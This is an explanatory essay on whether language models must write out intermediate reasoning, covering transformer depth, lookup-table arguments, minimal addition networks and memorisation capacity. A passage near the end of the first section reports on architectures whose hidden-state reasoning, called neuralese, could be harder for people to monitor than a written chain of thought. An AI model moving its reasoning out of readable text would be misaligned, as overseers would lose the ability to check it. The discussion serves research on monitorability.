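# Do language models need explicit intermediate reasoning to compute multi-step results, given limited parameter counts?

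## What counts as an intermediate step, and where a model could take it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It can also answer questions, and many questions take more than one step, such as a calculation with several operations or a puzzle about who is related to whom. A person solves these by working out intermediate results, perhaps on paper. Researchers want to know whether language models do the same, and whether they have to put the intermediate results into words. This matters partly because people can read words but can hardly read the numbers a network computes internally.

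A model's parameters, the numbers set during training and fixed afterwards, can hold only a limited amount of information. A model that correctly answers more questions than it has room to store answers for must therefore be working some of them out. Three further claims each need their own evidence: that the model reasons in steps, that those steps occur somewhere inside it, and that it needs to write them out.

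An intermediate result is a value that a method computes on the way to an answer. To multiply 17 by 24, one person might add 340 and 68, while another subtracts 17 from 425. Both get 408, but the first never computes 425, and the second never computes 340 or 68. The intermediate results therefore depend on the method used, and can't be determined from the question alone.

### One run through the layers

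A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. Each run through the whole network is called a forward pass and yields one new token.

The network is a stack of layers that process the input in a fixed order. (What follows describes the transformer, the design that nearly all leading models use.) For example, Moonshot AI's model card for *Kimi K3*, a 2026 model whose parameters anyone can download, lists 93 layers, a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, and 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion take part in processing any one token.

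For each token in the text the model keeps a hidden state, a long list of numbers (7,168 of them in Kimi K3). At the bottom of the stack this list encodes little beyond which token it is and where it stands. Each layer then changes it in two moves. Attention brings in information from the hidden states of other tokens, and a feed-forward network does further work on each token's state separately. In the standard design neither overwrites the list; both add to it. In the form that *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses, with simpler symbols, the update is

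h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + a(ℓ) + f(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is one token's hidden state after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is what attention contributes at that layer, and f(ℓ) is what the feed-forward network contributes. At the top, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) sets out, a final matrix turns the last token's hidden state into one score for every entry in the vocabulary, and a standard function, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities.

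He, Fan and colleagues explain in *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) that within a forward pass, a token's hidden state draws only on the layer below. It also cannot draw on tokens that come later in the text.

In *information flow in transformers*, the blogger nostalgebraist works through what this means for the text "Fido is a dog". Suppose the model has the text "Fido is a" and must produce "dog". It has already run "Fido" through every layer, and the results are still in memory. But when the lowest layers process "a", they can use only what the lowest layers computed for "Fido", which is not much. A result computed four-fifths of the way up the stack doesn't become available until the same height, when only a fifth of the layers remain to use it.

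This restriction seems pointless during generation, but it lets the computer process all the words of a training text in parallel. The whole text is available from the start, so the computer can run the first layer for every word, then the second layer for every word, and so on. If the first layer at "a" depended on the top layer's result for "Fido", the computer would have to process the words one at a time, as it did with the older recurrent networks. Nostalgebraist thinks parallel training probably accounts for most of the transformer's advantage over those networks.

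A forward pass is limited to a fixed number of sequential layers, called the network's depth, regardless of the question. A longer question increases the amount of work the network does in parallel, but not the number of layers.

### What writing a token changes

Each token a model produces after its last layer becomes part of the input to the next forward pass, so information from the last layer can return to the first through the text. A model can use this by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it gives its answer.

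Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe chain of thought as a form of working memory and the only way for information to pass from later layers to earlier ones. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, picture the model's computation as a grid, with tokens from left to right and layers from bottom to top. Between one written token and the next, information can move up or to the right but not down.

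Writing ten tokens therefore takes ten forward passes, and each pass can build on the tokens written before it. *What is neuralese and why is it bad?* (Linch, 2026) compares a single pass to a snap answer and the chain of thought to a journal that the model rereads before continuing. Many current models routinely write a chain of thought. Kimi K3 does so for every question because its "thinking" mode cannot be turned off.

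A written token can carry only a little information back to the first layer, though. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) puts one token at about 15 bits, against roughly 41,000 bits for a hidden state of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each. (With Kimi K3's larger vocabulary, a token comes to a little over 17 bits.) The hidden-state figure is its raw size, and the useful content may be far smaller. A token or two is enough for a name, but a tentative result spread over thousands of numbers gets back to the first layer only to the extent that the model can put it into words. The hidden states for the written tokens stay in memory, and later passes can use them, but only at the same layer as before.

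### Three ways to find the boss

*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) uses the example "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" Suppose Bob's mother is Carol and Carol's boss is Mary. The question chains these two facts, and researchers call the retrieval of each fact a hop. Carol, whom the question never names, is the bridge entity that links the two hops.

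The model may store the whole answer. Its parameters would then link the combination of Bob, mother and boss directly to Mary, which Johnston and colleagues would write as h(Bob, mother, boss) = Mary. A model with a separate entry like this for every question is a lookup table, and it answers only by retrieval. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme version, a machine that passes for intelligent because it holds an enormous table of inputs and outputs. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue against the suggestion that language models are real-world approximations of Block's machine. Such a table is logically possible because, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues note, a giant table of the correct output for every possible input can replace any function. But the table takes up a lot of space. With 1,000 people and 17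 kinds of relationship, a table of two-hop questions has 1,000 × 17 × 17 = 289,000 entries, while a list of the single facts has 17,000.

Memorisation is a broader term than lookup table. A model memorises when it answers from stored information about particular training examples instead of using a rule that also covers new ones. A model that memorises some answers and computes others is not a lookup table.

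The model could instead find Carol inside the network, without writing any intermediate text. At the token "mother", the hidden state can draw on "Bob", and the lower layers could retrieve Bob's mother, Carol. Some layers further up, the hidden state at "boss" could receive Carol through attention, and the layers above that could retrieve Carol's boss. The model would then output "Mary" after a single forward pass. Johnston and colleagues write this as f₂(f₁(Bob, mother), boss). They use two different functions because the model is already partway up the stack by the time it has Carol and cannot return to the layers that looked up Bob's mother, so the fact about Carol's boss has to be available higher up.

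Latent reasoning is multi-step computation in hidden states, without written steps. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, call it implicit reasoning and reserve "explicit" for steps in text. That usage is sensible, but "explicit" has a second sense that causes confusion in this debate. A result can also be explicit inside a network if the hidden states represent it as a distinct value that the right instrument could detect. Carol may be explicit in that sense although her name never appears in the text.

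The remaining possibility is that the model writes "Bob's mother is Carol" and continues. "Carol" is then an input to the first layer, so the model only has to work out who Carol's boss is, which is a one-hop question. It can do this with the same layers and stored facts it would use if asked about Carol directly. In symbols, this is f(f(Bob, mother), boss), with one function applied twice.

All of these methods use memory. The model must have learned that Carol works for Mary, because it can't derive that fact from a rule. The methods differ in whether the model stores the answer to the whole question or stores the separate facts and combines them. When people ask whether a model "memorises or reasons" about a question like Bob's, they are asking whether it combines stored facts.

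### Three questions that look like one

Whether a language model needs explicit intermediate reasoning involves three questions. Does the model compute its answer or retrieve it? If it computes the answer, does the computation pass through the intermediate result, here Carol? If so, must the model write that result down? A model could arrive at "Mary" in several ways, and the answers to these questions differ among them.

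| What the model does | Computes the answer? | Passes through Carol? | Writes "Carol"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieves "Mary" as the stored answer to the whole question | No | No | No |
| Infers "Mary" from Bob's home town | Yes | No | No |
| Finds Carol, then Mary, in its hidden states | Yes | Yes | No |
| Writes "Carol", then looks up her boss | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Retrieves "Mary", but writes a line about Carol first | No | No | Yes |

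The home town case is the easiest to overlook. In this example, Bob comes from a small place where nearly every adult works at a mill that Mary runs. A model that has learned this can answer "Mary" for Bob and for any other child in the town, even if its training data never included the question for that child. It is computing, in that it applies a rule to a new case, but it never identifies Carol and would get the answer wrong if she were the town's doctor. Researchers use the term "shortcut" for this kind of method, which gets many answers right without the computation that the task seems to require. Pan and colleagues describe models that link the first person or thing in a question directly to the answer and skip the bridge entity.

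A sound method can also skip the expected intermediate result. There are usually several ways to compute an answer, so showing that a model actually computes 17 × 24 does not show that it produced 340 (17 × 20) along the way. It may have computed 17 × 25 = 425 and subtracted 17.

The answer can also vary within one model. A model might have stored the name of a famous person's mother, whose family appears often in its training data, but have to combine two facts for Bob. Beckmann and Queloz recommend asking which mechanisms handle a given task in a given model, rather than where language models as a class belong.

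Even if the computation does go through Carol, it may do so silently, in the model's hidden states. If the model writes her name, that alone doesn't show that it had to. Korbak and colleagues distinguish the necessity to think out loud, where a model can't do the task otherwise, from the propensity to think out loud, where it writes the steps even though it could do the task without them. Telling these apart requires testing what the same model can do when it isn't allowed to write the steps. In the extreme case, a model has the answer "Mary" stored from the start and writes a line about Carol because explanations usually contain one, so the written step has no effect on the answer.

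Whether a model needs explicit intermediate steps depends on the task as well as on the model. A deep network may be able to compute two hops in a single pass, but it may not be able to compute two hundred, each depending on the one before, unless it finds a more efficient method than following the chain.

The answer also depends on the architecture, because some designs let results from later layers return to earlier ones. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) deals with models that feed a newly computed hidden state back in as the next input, where an ordinary model would feed in a written token. Some writers reserve "latent reasoning" for designs like this, which give the model extra passes without extra words. *Recycler* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) keeps the written tokens and sends the previous token's hidden state along with each one. Other designs, which Zhu and colleagues survey,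 run the same layers several times within one pass. In September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor, according to Hashim's *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026). TechCrunch called the technique "recurrent depth" in a story excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). A model with this kind of return path could identify Carol in its later layers, pass that result back as a list of numbers that nobody can read at sight, and look up her boss with the layers it had used to find Bob's mother.

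## The argument from size: why a small network cannot be a lookup table

People suspected machines of merely looking up their answers long before there were language models. The suspicion grew out of Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine. The machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, traces the objection to Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, who remarked in 1956 that a machine with a complete set of prepared responses would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking without thinking in the usual sense.

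### A machine that converses by lookup

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a conversational lookup table in detail. A large team of programmers writes down every conversation that two parties could type within an hour and in which one party's replies all make sense, and stores them on tape. To make those replies convincing, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the judge answers, the machine keeps only the conversations that match all three sentences so far, and continues in the same way.

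The machine would converse as well as Aunt Bertha, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the thinking took place before the conversation began. Two systems could respond identically in every situation even if one of them were a lookup table, so he concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

Block expected the objection that the table would be too big. He roughly estimated that there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation takes about a hundred of them, which gives 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that his argument concerns the concept of intelligence, so the machine only has to be logically possible. He also thought programmers could shrink the table by restricting the vocabulary, storing shared openings only once, or having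 the machine imitate a bored person who half listens and falls back on stock phrases. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) rules out such methods because the table must be exhaustive and can't rest on vaguely imagined tricks. That seems right, because a machine that covers gaps in its table with tricks no longer answers by lookup alone, so Block would need a new argument for his verdict on it.

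A defender of behavioural tests could require the system to respond sensibly without a store that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block answers that this concedes his point, since the requirement concerns what happens inside the system. Shieber accepts that Block is right in principle but argues that a judge can check the requirement from outside.

His argument supposes that the judge draws 100 conversations at random from all the possible ones, and the machine handles at least 75 of them. If the machine could handle fewer than half of all conversations, it would do this well at most about once in 500 tries. With 1,000 conversations and the same pass rate, the figure is about once in 10^27. A good result is therefore evidence about conversations that never took place, and the table is so large because it must cover those too. The storage needed for replies to the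 judge's actual questions grows linearly with the length of the questions, but the number of questions the judge might have asked grows exponentially.

Shieber then sets a deliberately generous limit of 10^200 bits, or about 2^670, on what the universe could store. English carries roughly one bit per character, so a table covering every possible input would exceed this limit after about 670 characters, or 140 words, which is less than a minute of speech. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, refined the figure to 37 seconds, and to 27 after allowing for the time a signal needs to cross the store. A store one mile in radius, holding a terabit per cubic centimetre, could cover less than six seconds of speech.

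Block asks whether a lookup table that can hold a conversation is conceivable, and it is. Language models are actual machines, so the relevant question for them is Shieber's, which is whether an actual machine questioned by a judge could be such a table. A model's parameter count limits the size of the table it could store far more tightly than the size of the universe does.

### The summation room

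The computer scientist Hector Levesque's 2009 paper *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* applied the same idea to arithmetic, where everyone agrees on the right answers. Levesque was arguing against the philosopher John Searle, who had imagined answering Chinese messages by following a rule book, without understanding a word. Levesque instead imagined a person in a room who can't add but receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and must send out each total by following a book of instructions.

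With Book A, the person is clearly looking up the total, not adding. The book has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on for twenty levels, so the twenty numbers lead to a single entry. But Book A would need 10^200 entries, which is more than the number of atoms in the universe. Storing only some of the entries wouldn't help, because a random list of twenty numbers would almost never be among them.

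Book B is a pamphlet containing a 10 × 10 table of the sums of single digits and four short procedures for working through the columns from right to left and carrying. Levesque argues that anyone who memorises Book B has learned to add, even if they don't realise that the marks are numbers. He also argues that once the big table is impossible, a person can get the totals only by taking the numbers apart, working on the pieces and combining the results, and that any general procedure of this kind should be called "addition".

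In Levesque's examples, there is no sharp line between storing and calculating. Book D handles two columns at a time, using a table of 10,000 entries. Book C works down the list by repeatedly using a device that stores the sum of any two ten-digit numbers, 10^20 entries in all. He counts both as adding. But if the room only had to add two ten-digit numbers, the device would give the answer in one step, and its user would just be looking it up. Levesque thought such a device was at the very limit of what engineers could build in 2009, so physics alone doesn't rule out a table for two numbers. Ruling one out for a particular machine requires knowing how much that machine can store.

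### The argument in six steps

Applied to a neural network, the argument runs as follows.

1. The network's parameters store a bounded number of bits.
2. A lookup table for the task needs more bits than that.
3. The network answers correctly across the task.
4. So it does not answer from a table of the whole task.
5. So it computes at least some of its answers.
6. So it computes the intermediate results.

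A counting argument shows when a network is too small to store an arbitrary lookup table. A network of fixed design with P parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(bP) possible parameter settings, so it can compute at most 2^(bP) different functions, where a function assigns an answer to every input. If the task has N possible inputs and M possible answers to each, there are M^N functions. A lookup table that can hold any of them needs N × log₂(M) bits. If bP is smaller than this, there are more functions than settings, so by the pigeonhole principle there are some functions that the network cannot compute with any setting.

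For example, a network with only 8 bits of parameters has 256 possible settings, while ten yes-or-no questions have 2^10 = 1,024 possible answer keys. So there are at least 768 keys the network can't produce, but we can't tell which ones from the count alone. "Yes to everything" may well be a key it can produce, and if that is the correct key, the network could get all ten questions right. It still wouldn't be a lookup table, because a table could store any of the 1,024 keys.

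### Adding two ten-digit numbers

There are 10^10 numbers of up to ten digits, so there are 10^20 questions of the form a + b. The sum can be anything from 0 to 19,999,999,998, and identifying one of about 2 × 10^10 values takes about 34 bits. The full table therefore needs 10^20 × 34 = 3.4 × 10^21 bits. (Storing a + b and b + a only once would halve that.) Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, at 16 bits each, come to about 4.5 × 10^13 bits, so the full table is about 75 million times larger than the model.

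Networks that add ten-digit numbers can be tiny. Early in 2026 Dimitris Papailiopoulos asked two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to train the smallest transformer they could that adds ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. Claude Code's had 6,080 parameters and Codex's had 1,644. He then opened the challenge to everyone, with one leaderboard for trained networks and another for networks whose parameters are set by hand. By April the record was 62 parameters for trained networks and 10 for hand-built ones, and neither record-holding network made an error in the test. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026), a report written with the AI model Claude, describes a trained network with 57 parameters.

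The last column of the table shows how many unrelated sums each network could store if every parameter were a 64-bit number used only to hold answers. The table lists some builders by their user names.

| Network | Parameters | Origin | Sums it could store |
|---|---|---|---|
| lokimorty's | 10 | Built by hand | 19 |
| alexlitz's | 36 | Built by hand | 67 |
| Zarechnev's | 57 | Trained | 107 |
| tbukic's | 62 | Trained | 116 |
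| Codex's | 1,644 | Trained | about 3,100 |
| Claude Code's | 6,080 | Trained | about 11,400 |

All of them write the answer one digit at a time, with one forward pass per digit. The rules require the surrounding software to be generic, so that the network does the adding rather than the software.

Zarechnev's network writes the units digit first, as children do on paper. It has one layer, and each hidden state consists of five numbers, two for the digit and three for its position. The ten digits are evenly spaced along an arc of a circle, so three parameters replace a list of twenty coordinates. Attention selects tokens only by position. Two units in the feed-forward network detect carries, and the network fails if it has only one.

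The programmer alexlitz's 36-parameter network uses a different method, which *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* explains. The network gets the powers of ten from attention that weakens tenfold with each further position. It multiplies each digit by its power of ten and adds the results, so a single number in the hidden state represents the whole total. It then writes the digits from left to right. For 5,278 + 3,194, the number represents 8,472. The network compares this with one value for each candidate digit, including 7,500, 8,500 and 9,500. The closest is 8,500, so it writes 8. That leaves 472, which is closest to 450, so it writes 4. The last digit needs slightly different treatment. The network never handles carries, such as the 1 carried from 8 + 4. The method needs unusually precise arithmetic, because one number has to hold up to eleven digits.

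A hand-built network proves that a design can represent addition, and a trained one also shows that a general learning method can find the solution by starting from random parameters and improving them in small steps. Zarechnev explains that trained networks need more parameters than hand-built ones partly because they require certain scaling weights and their carry detectors are less sharp. alexlitz doubts that training could find the 36-parameter solution, because the enormous scores it gives the candidate digits would make training unstable.

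The training recipe also matters. *Smallest GPT for Addition* (2026) keeps a standard design and gets below 300 parameters by training first on sums of varying length and then fine-tuning. Long chains of carries are very rare in random sums, so Zarechnev included many more of them early in training and then gradually cut back. With this change, all three training runs of an earlier 74-parameter version succeeded, compared with about one in ten before.

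### Where the premises hold

A network's parameters can hold only a bounded number of bits, because computers store each one with limited precision. In practice, networks retain less than this limit. But the limit doesn't cover information outside the parameters, which some language models can get by searching the web or running a calculator. Levesque excludes this kind of help by barring the person in his room from phoning a friend.

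The design of a network also holds information, and people count parameters in different ways. alexlitz's network has 36 parameters if one ignores values that only copy a number from one place to another, and 95 if one counts every non-zero entry. Papailiopoulos counts a repeated value once and leaves out fixed codes for position. So a full description of the ten-parameter network includes its program code as well as its ten numbers. The network still cannot be a lookup table, because even 100 kilobytes of code, used purely as storage, would hold fewer than 25,000 sums.

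Whether a lookup table would fit in the network depends on the task. A table for ten-digit addition clearly would not. But the earlier table of 289,000 two-hop questions about 1,000 people needs only about 10 bits per answer, or 2.9 million bits in all. At 16 bits per parameter, about 180,000 parameters would hold it. Large language models have many thousands of times more, so size alone can't show that a model combines facts to answer such questions.

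Nobody can check a network's answers to all 10^20 sums. The leaderboard tests 10,000 random pairs and ten difficult cases. Random pairs are good evidence about typical sums, for the reason Shieber gives, but poor evidence about rare ones. For example, a carry that starts in the units and runs through all nine other columns occurs in about one random sum in two billion. But the argument from size doesn't require the network to get every sum right, because a table covering only half of them would still take 1.7 × 10^21 bits.

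The argument from size requires the sample of questions to be representative of the whole task. If the judge asks only common questions, a small lookup table can do well. Block proposed a hybrid of this kind, with a small store of conversations and a set of tricks for everything else.

If the three premises hold, the network doesn't answer from a single table of the whole task. It may still use small tables for parts of the task, as Book B does for single digits. It may also store the answers to some questions and compute the rest. Here "computes" means only that the network uses some method shorter than the table, which could be a sound procedure or a shortcut.

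### Every possible question, or only the training data

"The network is too small to have memorised it" can mean that the network is too small to store the answer to every possible question, or that it is too small to store the examples in its training data. People often confuse these claims, but they support different conclusions.

Suppose that a network with a billion parameters is trained on a million ten-digit sums. At 16 bits per parameter, it has 16 billion bits. The million sums, questions and answers together, take up about 100 million bits, so the network could store them 160 times over. A table of all possible ten-digit sums would be 200 billion times too big to fit. Even so, the network could answer every training question correctly by memorizing the answers, without being able to add. Only correct answers to sums outside its training data would show that it does more than recall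 stored answers.

If a network is too small to store its training examples but gets them all right, it must have found some regularity in them. We can conclude this without testing it on new examples. But the regularity may not cover the whole task. If none of the training sums involved a carry, a network could fit them all by adding each column separately, and it would then get 18 + 25 wrong.

Early in training, the network gets many single digits right but almost no complete sums. It has probably learned partial rules, such as how to add two digits when nothing carries. Zarechnev describes this phase as memorisation, but the network has room for about a hundred sums at most, so it can't have memorised many of them.

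The same confusion can affect a test. Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* sets the rules of a similar contest, in which entrants submit a file of up to one megabyte and the organisers test it on 10,010 sums. No file of that size could contain the table of all sums. But the test questions and their answers would fit in an eighth of a megabyte, so an entrant who knew them in advance could submit a lookup table that covered the whole test. Paradigm runs a series of checks to keep out hard-coded lookup tables.

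### Why the last step fails

A few lines of instructions can generate the entire addition table, even though its entries take up 3.4 × 10^21 bits when written out separately. Few functions can be compressed this much. Networks just ten bits smaller than the table can produce at most one function in 1,024, by the pigeonhole count. Addition is one of the rare exceptions, as is any other task with a short rule. For such a task, the size of the table doesn't indicate how difficult the task is or how large a network it needs.

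The table's size also doesn't show how many steps the task takes. Reading two ten-digit numbers and repeating the first has the same 10^20 possible inputs as adding them, and its table would need 3.3 × 10^21 bits, almost as many as addition's. A small network that does this correctly isn't using the table, so steps 1 to 5 of the argument all hold. Yet the network only copies digits and has no intermediate result to compute.

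Addition does seem to require intermediate results, but the argument from size can't show which ones. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024), Quirke, Neo and Barez analyzed trained transformers that add numbers of five, six or ten digits and write the answer from left to right. The first digit is the hardest, because it may depend on a carry that starts at the last digit. They found that the networks sort each pair of digits into three cases: a sum of 10 or more always produces a carry, 8 or less never does, and 9 does only if a carry arrives from the right. The networks then combine these results to work out every carry. To test this account, the researchers replaced the output of individual components with an average value and checked which sums went wrong.

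Quirke and colleagues found the same method in all seven addition networks they compared. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* describes an earlier one-layer network that was right about 99% of the time but failed on sums like 77778 + 22222, where a carry has to pass through several columns. It computed whether each pair of digits produced a carry on its own, but couldn't pass a carry along a long chain of columns.

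These networks compute carries, while alexlitz's computes a running total without carries. All of them are far too small to store the table of ten-digit sums, but researchers can't tell from a network's size which method it uses. They know the methods because they designed the networks or examined their internals.

Levesque's conclusion is compatible with this. His argument is meant to show that the person in the room adds, and it leaves open how. He points out that a method found in 1962 multiplies two n-digit numbers in about n^1.58 steps, where the school method takes about n², and that it is still multiplication although it works differently. To infer from his argument that a network computes a particular intermediate result, such as a carry or the name of Bob's mother, one would have to show that every method small enough to fit in the network computes it, and alexlitz's 36-parameter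 model is a counterexample for carries.

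## How much a network can memorise per parameter

Trained networks store far less information than the precision of their parameters would allow. A model's capacity is the most information it can store about its training data, usually given in bits per parameter. Capacity matters for the argument from size because the lower it is, the more tasks have lookup tables too large for the model to store.

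### Measuring with data that has no pattern

Memorisation is hard to measure with ordinary text, because a model that correctly completes a sentence from its training data may have memorised it or guessed it from grammar and general knowledge. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training models on random sequences of 64 tokens, with each token drawn independently from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, and each sequence carries 704. No sequence helps to predict any other, so whatever information a trained model has about a sequence, it must have stored during training.

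The probability that the model gives to the correct token shows how much it knows. If that probability is p, someone using the model's predictions needs another −log₂ p bits to identify the token. This comes to 11 bits if the model is guessing blindly, 1 bit if it gives the right token a probability of one half, and nothing if it is certain. Subtracting what the model still leaves open from what the data contain gives the amount stored:

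bits stored = H(D) − L(D)

Here H(D) is the information in the training set D, and L(D) is the sum of −log₂ p over all its tokens.

Suppose a model with 1.25 million parameters trains on 10,000 sequences of 64 tokens each, and afterwards gives every correct token a probability of 1/16. Encoding each token then takes 4 bits, so a sequence takes 256 bits instead of the original 704. The model has therefore stored 448 bits per sequence, which is 4.48 million bits over the whole training set, or about 3.6 bits per parameter.

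Morris and colleagues trained models of the GPT-2 design (an early OpenAI language model), with roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on larger and larger datasets until the amount memorised stopped rising. They took the highest amount as the capacity. They needed the larger sets because a model with spare capacity will store a small set completely, and the result then reflects the size of the set. The average was 3.5 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision, and their headline figure is 3.6. At 32-bit precision it was 3.8, so doubling the bits in each parameter raised capacity by less than a tenth. These are lower bounds, since training may miss parameter values that would store more.

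Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, used the same method on a model with 2.2 million parameters and measured 3.95 bits per parameter. The model appeared to store less than a quarter of a bit about each of 1,024 random sequences it had never seen, which is a good sign that the method measures little besides storage. The figure was only 3.0 bits per parameter after 16,000 training steps, and it was still rising slowly at 256,000.

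### Invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured capacity for something closer to everyday facts. They generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people, such as Anya Briar Forger, born on October 2, 1996, who studied communications at MIT. A program picks each person's pronoun, birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random from fixed lists. That allows

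2 × 67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 ≈ 2.1 × 10^14

combinations, or 47.6 bits per person. Knowing which names exist takes a few more bits. With 10 million people out of 160 million possible names, it is about 4 bits each, so the whole set contains about 516 million bits. A model that learned it perfectly with 258 million parameters would be storing 2 bits per parameter. For an imperfect model, Allen-Zhu and Li subtract the remaining uncertainty as before, but only for the words that state facts. Getting "received mentorship and guidance from" right earns no credit.

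When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, usually in different wording, capacity peaked at or slightly above 2 bits per parameter and never exceeded 2.3. This held for both deep and shallow models, from 1 million to 500 million parameters. With only 100 exposures to each fact, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter. After some further training, the models could also use the stored facts, for example to answer a direct question about someone's birthday.

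Rounding the trained parameters to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, capacity for the useful facts fell twentyfold. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of two. Much of the web resembles this junk, so 2 bits per parameter is probably too high for the facts a model learns there.

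### Why the estimates differ

Part of the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter arises because Allen-Zhu and Li don't count the capacity that a model trained on biographies uses to learn to write English. A model trained on random sequences doesn't need to learn this.

Repetition may also explain part of the difference. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps of 2,048 sequences each. One of their models, with 6.9 million parameters, could hold about 36,000 sequences, and a training run of that length would show it each sequence more than 50,000 times. But repetition can't be the whole explanation, because Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, allowed up to 40,000 exposures and still found only about 2 bits per parameter.

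They were looking for the smallest transformer that memorises N facts without a single error. Their facts have the form (Paris, capital of, France), except that a program picks the last item at random. For one-layer transformers and 45 to 49,920 facts, the smallest workable hidden state had about

d = 2.756 × ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09

numbers in it. So doubling the number of facts adds only about two numbers to the hidden state.

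Basareh and colleagues get 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for their larger sets, counting all parameters. Counting only the transformer's layers would give a far higher figure than any other estimate. The largest set contains about 700,000 bits, and the layers of the transformer that memorised it have 4,617 parameters, which would be 150 bits each. Parameters with 16 or 32 bits of precision can't hold that much. The rest of the information is in the embedding table, which lists the starting hidden state of every token. Every person, place or thing in this experiment has its own token, so the table grows with the number of facts, and for the largest set it makes up 99% of the parameters.

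Capacity per parameter is somewhat lower if the model must recall its data perfectly. In the biography experiments, models recalled the data nearly perfectly as long as it needed no more than 1.8 bits per parameter. Models given more data than that stored slightly more in total but recalled it less accurately. Capacity also depends on the experimental set-up. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured 0.785 bits per parameter in small two-layer transformers that learned random answers to four-token inputs. Because there is no universal constant, a range of about 1 to 4 bits per parameter is safer for calculations than any single figure.

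These models are all small by current standards, but large ones also seem to have a storage limit. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 93 models with publicly known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 factual questions that ranged from well known to very obscure. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count, which explained 91% of the variation. For models that, like Kimi K3, use only some of their parameters for any one token, the total count predicted accuracy better than the number in use. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although reasoning per parameter improved quickly over the same period. Better training can evidently make a model of a given size more skilled, but it doesn't noticeably increase the number of obscure facts the model can store.

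### When the data outgrow the model

Morris and colleagues then trained models on real web text, where learning general patterns helps. To separate general learning from memorisation, they compared each model with a reference model trained on much more text. They counted whatever the reference model could predict about a passage as general knowledge, and only what the trained model could predict beyond that as memorisation.

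As the training set grew, models memorised more until they reached their capacity, then memorised less and began to generalise. Their predictions on new text got worse as the training set approached capacity and improved quickly once it exceeded capacity. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model with no room for individual passages has to share information between them, and that this produces general rules. They also tested whether models could complete training passages word for word when given the first half. Models trained on the largest sets completed unseen passages about as often as training passages, so their successes came from good prediction rather than memory.

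It would be easy to conclude that a model memorises whenever it has room. Song and Ye show that this is wrong for at least one task, division in remainder arithmetic. Small transformers with more than enough capacity to memorise the training examples learned the rule straight away, and were right on new examples as soon as they were right on the old ones. The reason seems to be speed. Memorising random answers took about

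12 × e^(11.1 × f)

passes through the data, where f is the share of the model's capacity that the data would fill. At a tenth of capacity that is under 40 passes, and at half it is about 3,100. A model that would be half full therefore has plenty of time to find the rule first. Much larger models memorise quickly and may generalise only later, a delay known as grokking.

*Too Big to Think* (Barron and White, 2025) reports a sharper trade-off between memorising and generalising. Barron and White trained transformers of four sizes to add and subtract single digits, holding back the four problems that combine 5 and 7. The smallest model, with about 1,460 parameters, solved each of the four in all ten attempts. The three larger models, with about 5,300 to 10.6 million parameters, solved every training problem but none of the four. On a separate task of memorising 50 capital cities, the smallest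 model got 8% right and the other three got them all right.

Barron and White say the smallest model had to find the rule because it had no room to memorise, but the size of the training set doesn't fit this explanation well. The set had 196 problems with 19 possible answers to each kind, or about 830 bits, so the model could have stored every answer at less than 1 bit per parameter. Song and Ye's account, in which a small model finds the rule before it manages to memorise, fits better.

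The rule was also narrow. On problems with numbers between 10 and 19, the same model got no additions right and about 5% of subtractions. There were only four held-back problems, and each model's reported score was its best from many checks during training, which overstates the ability of a model that succeeds only occasionally. When the training data combined arithmetic and capitals, no model of any size solved the held-back problems.

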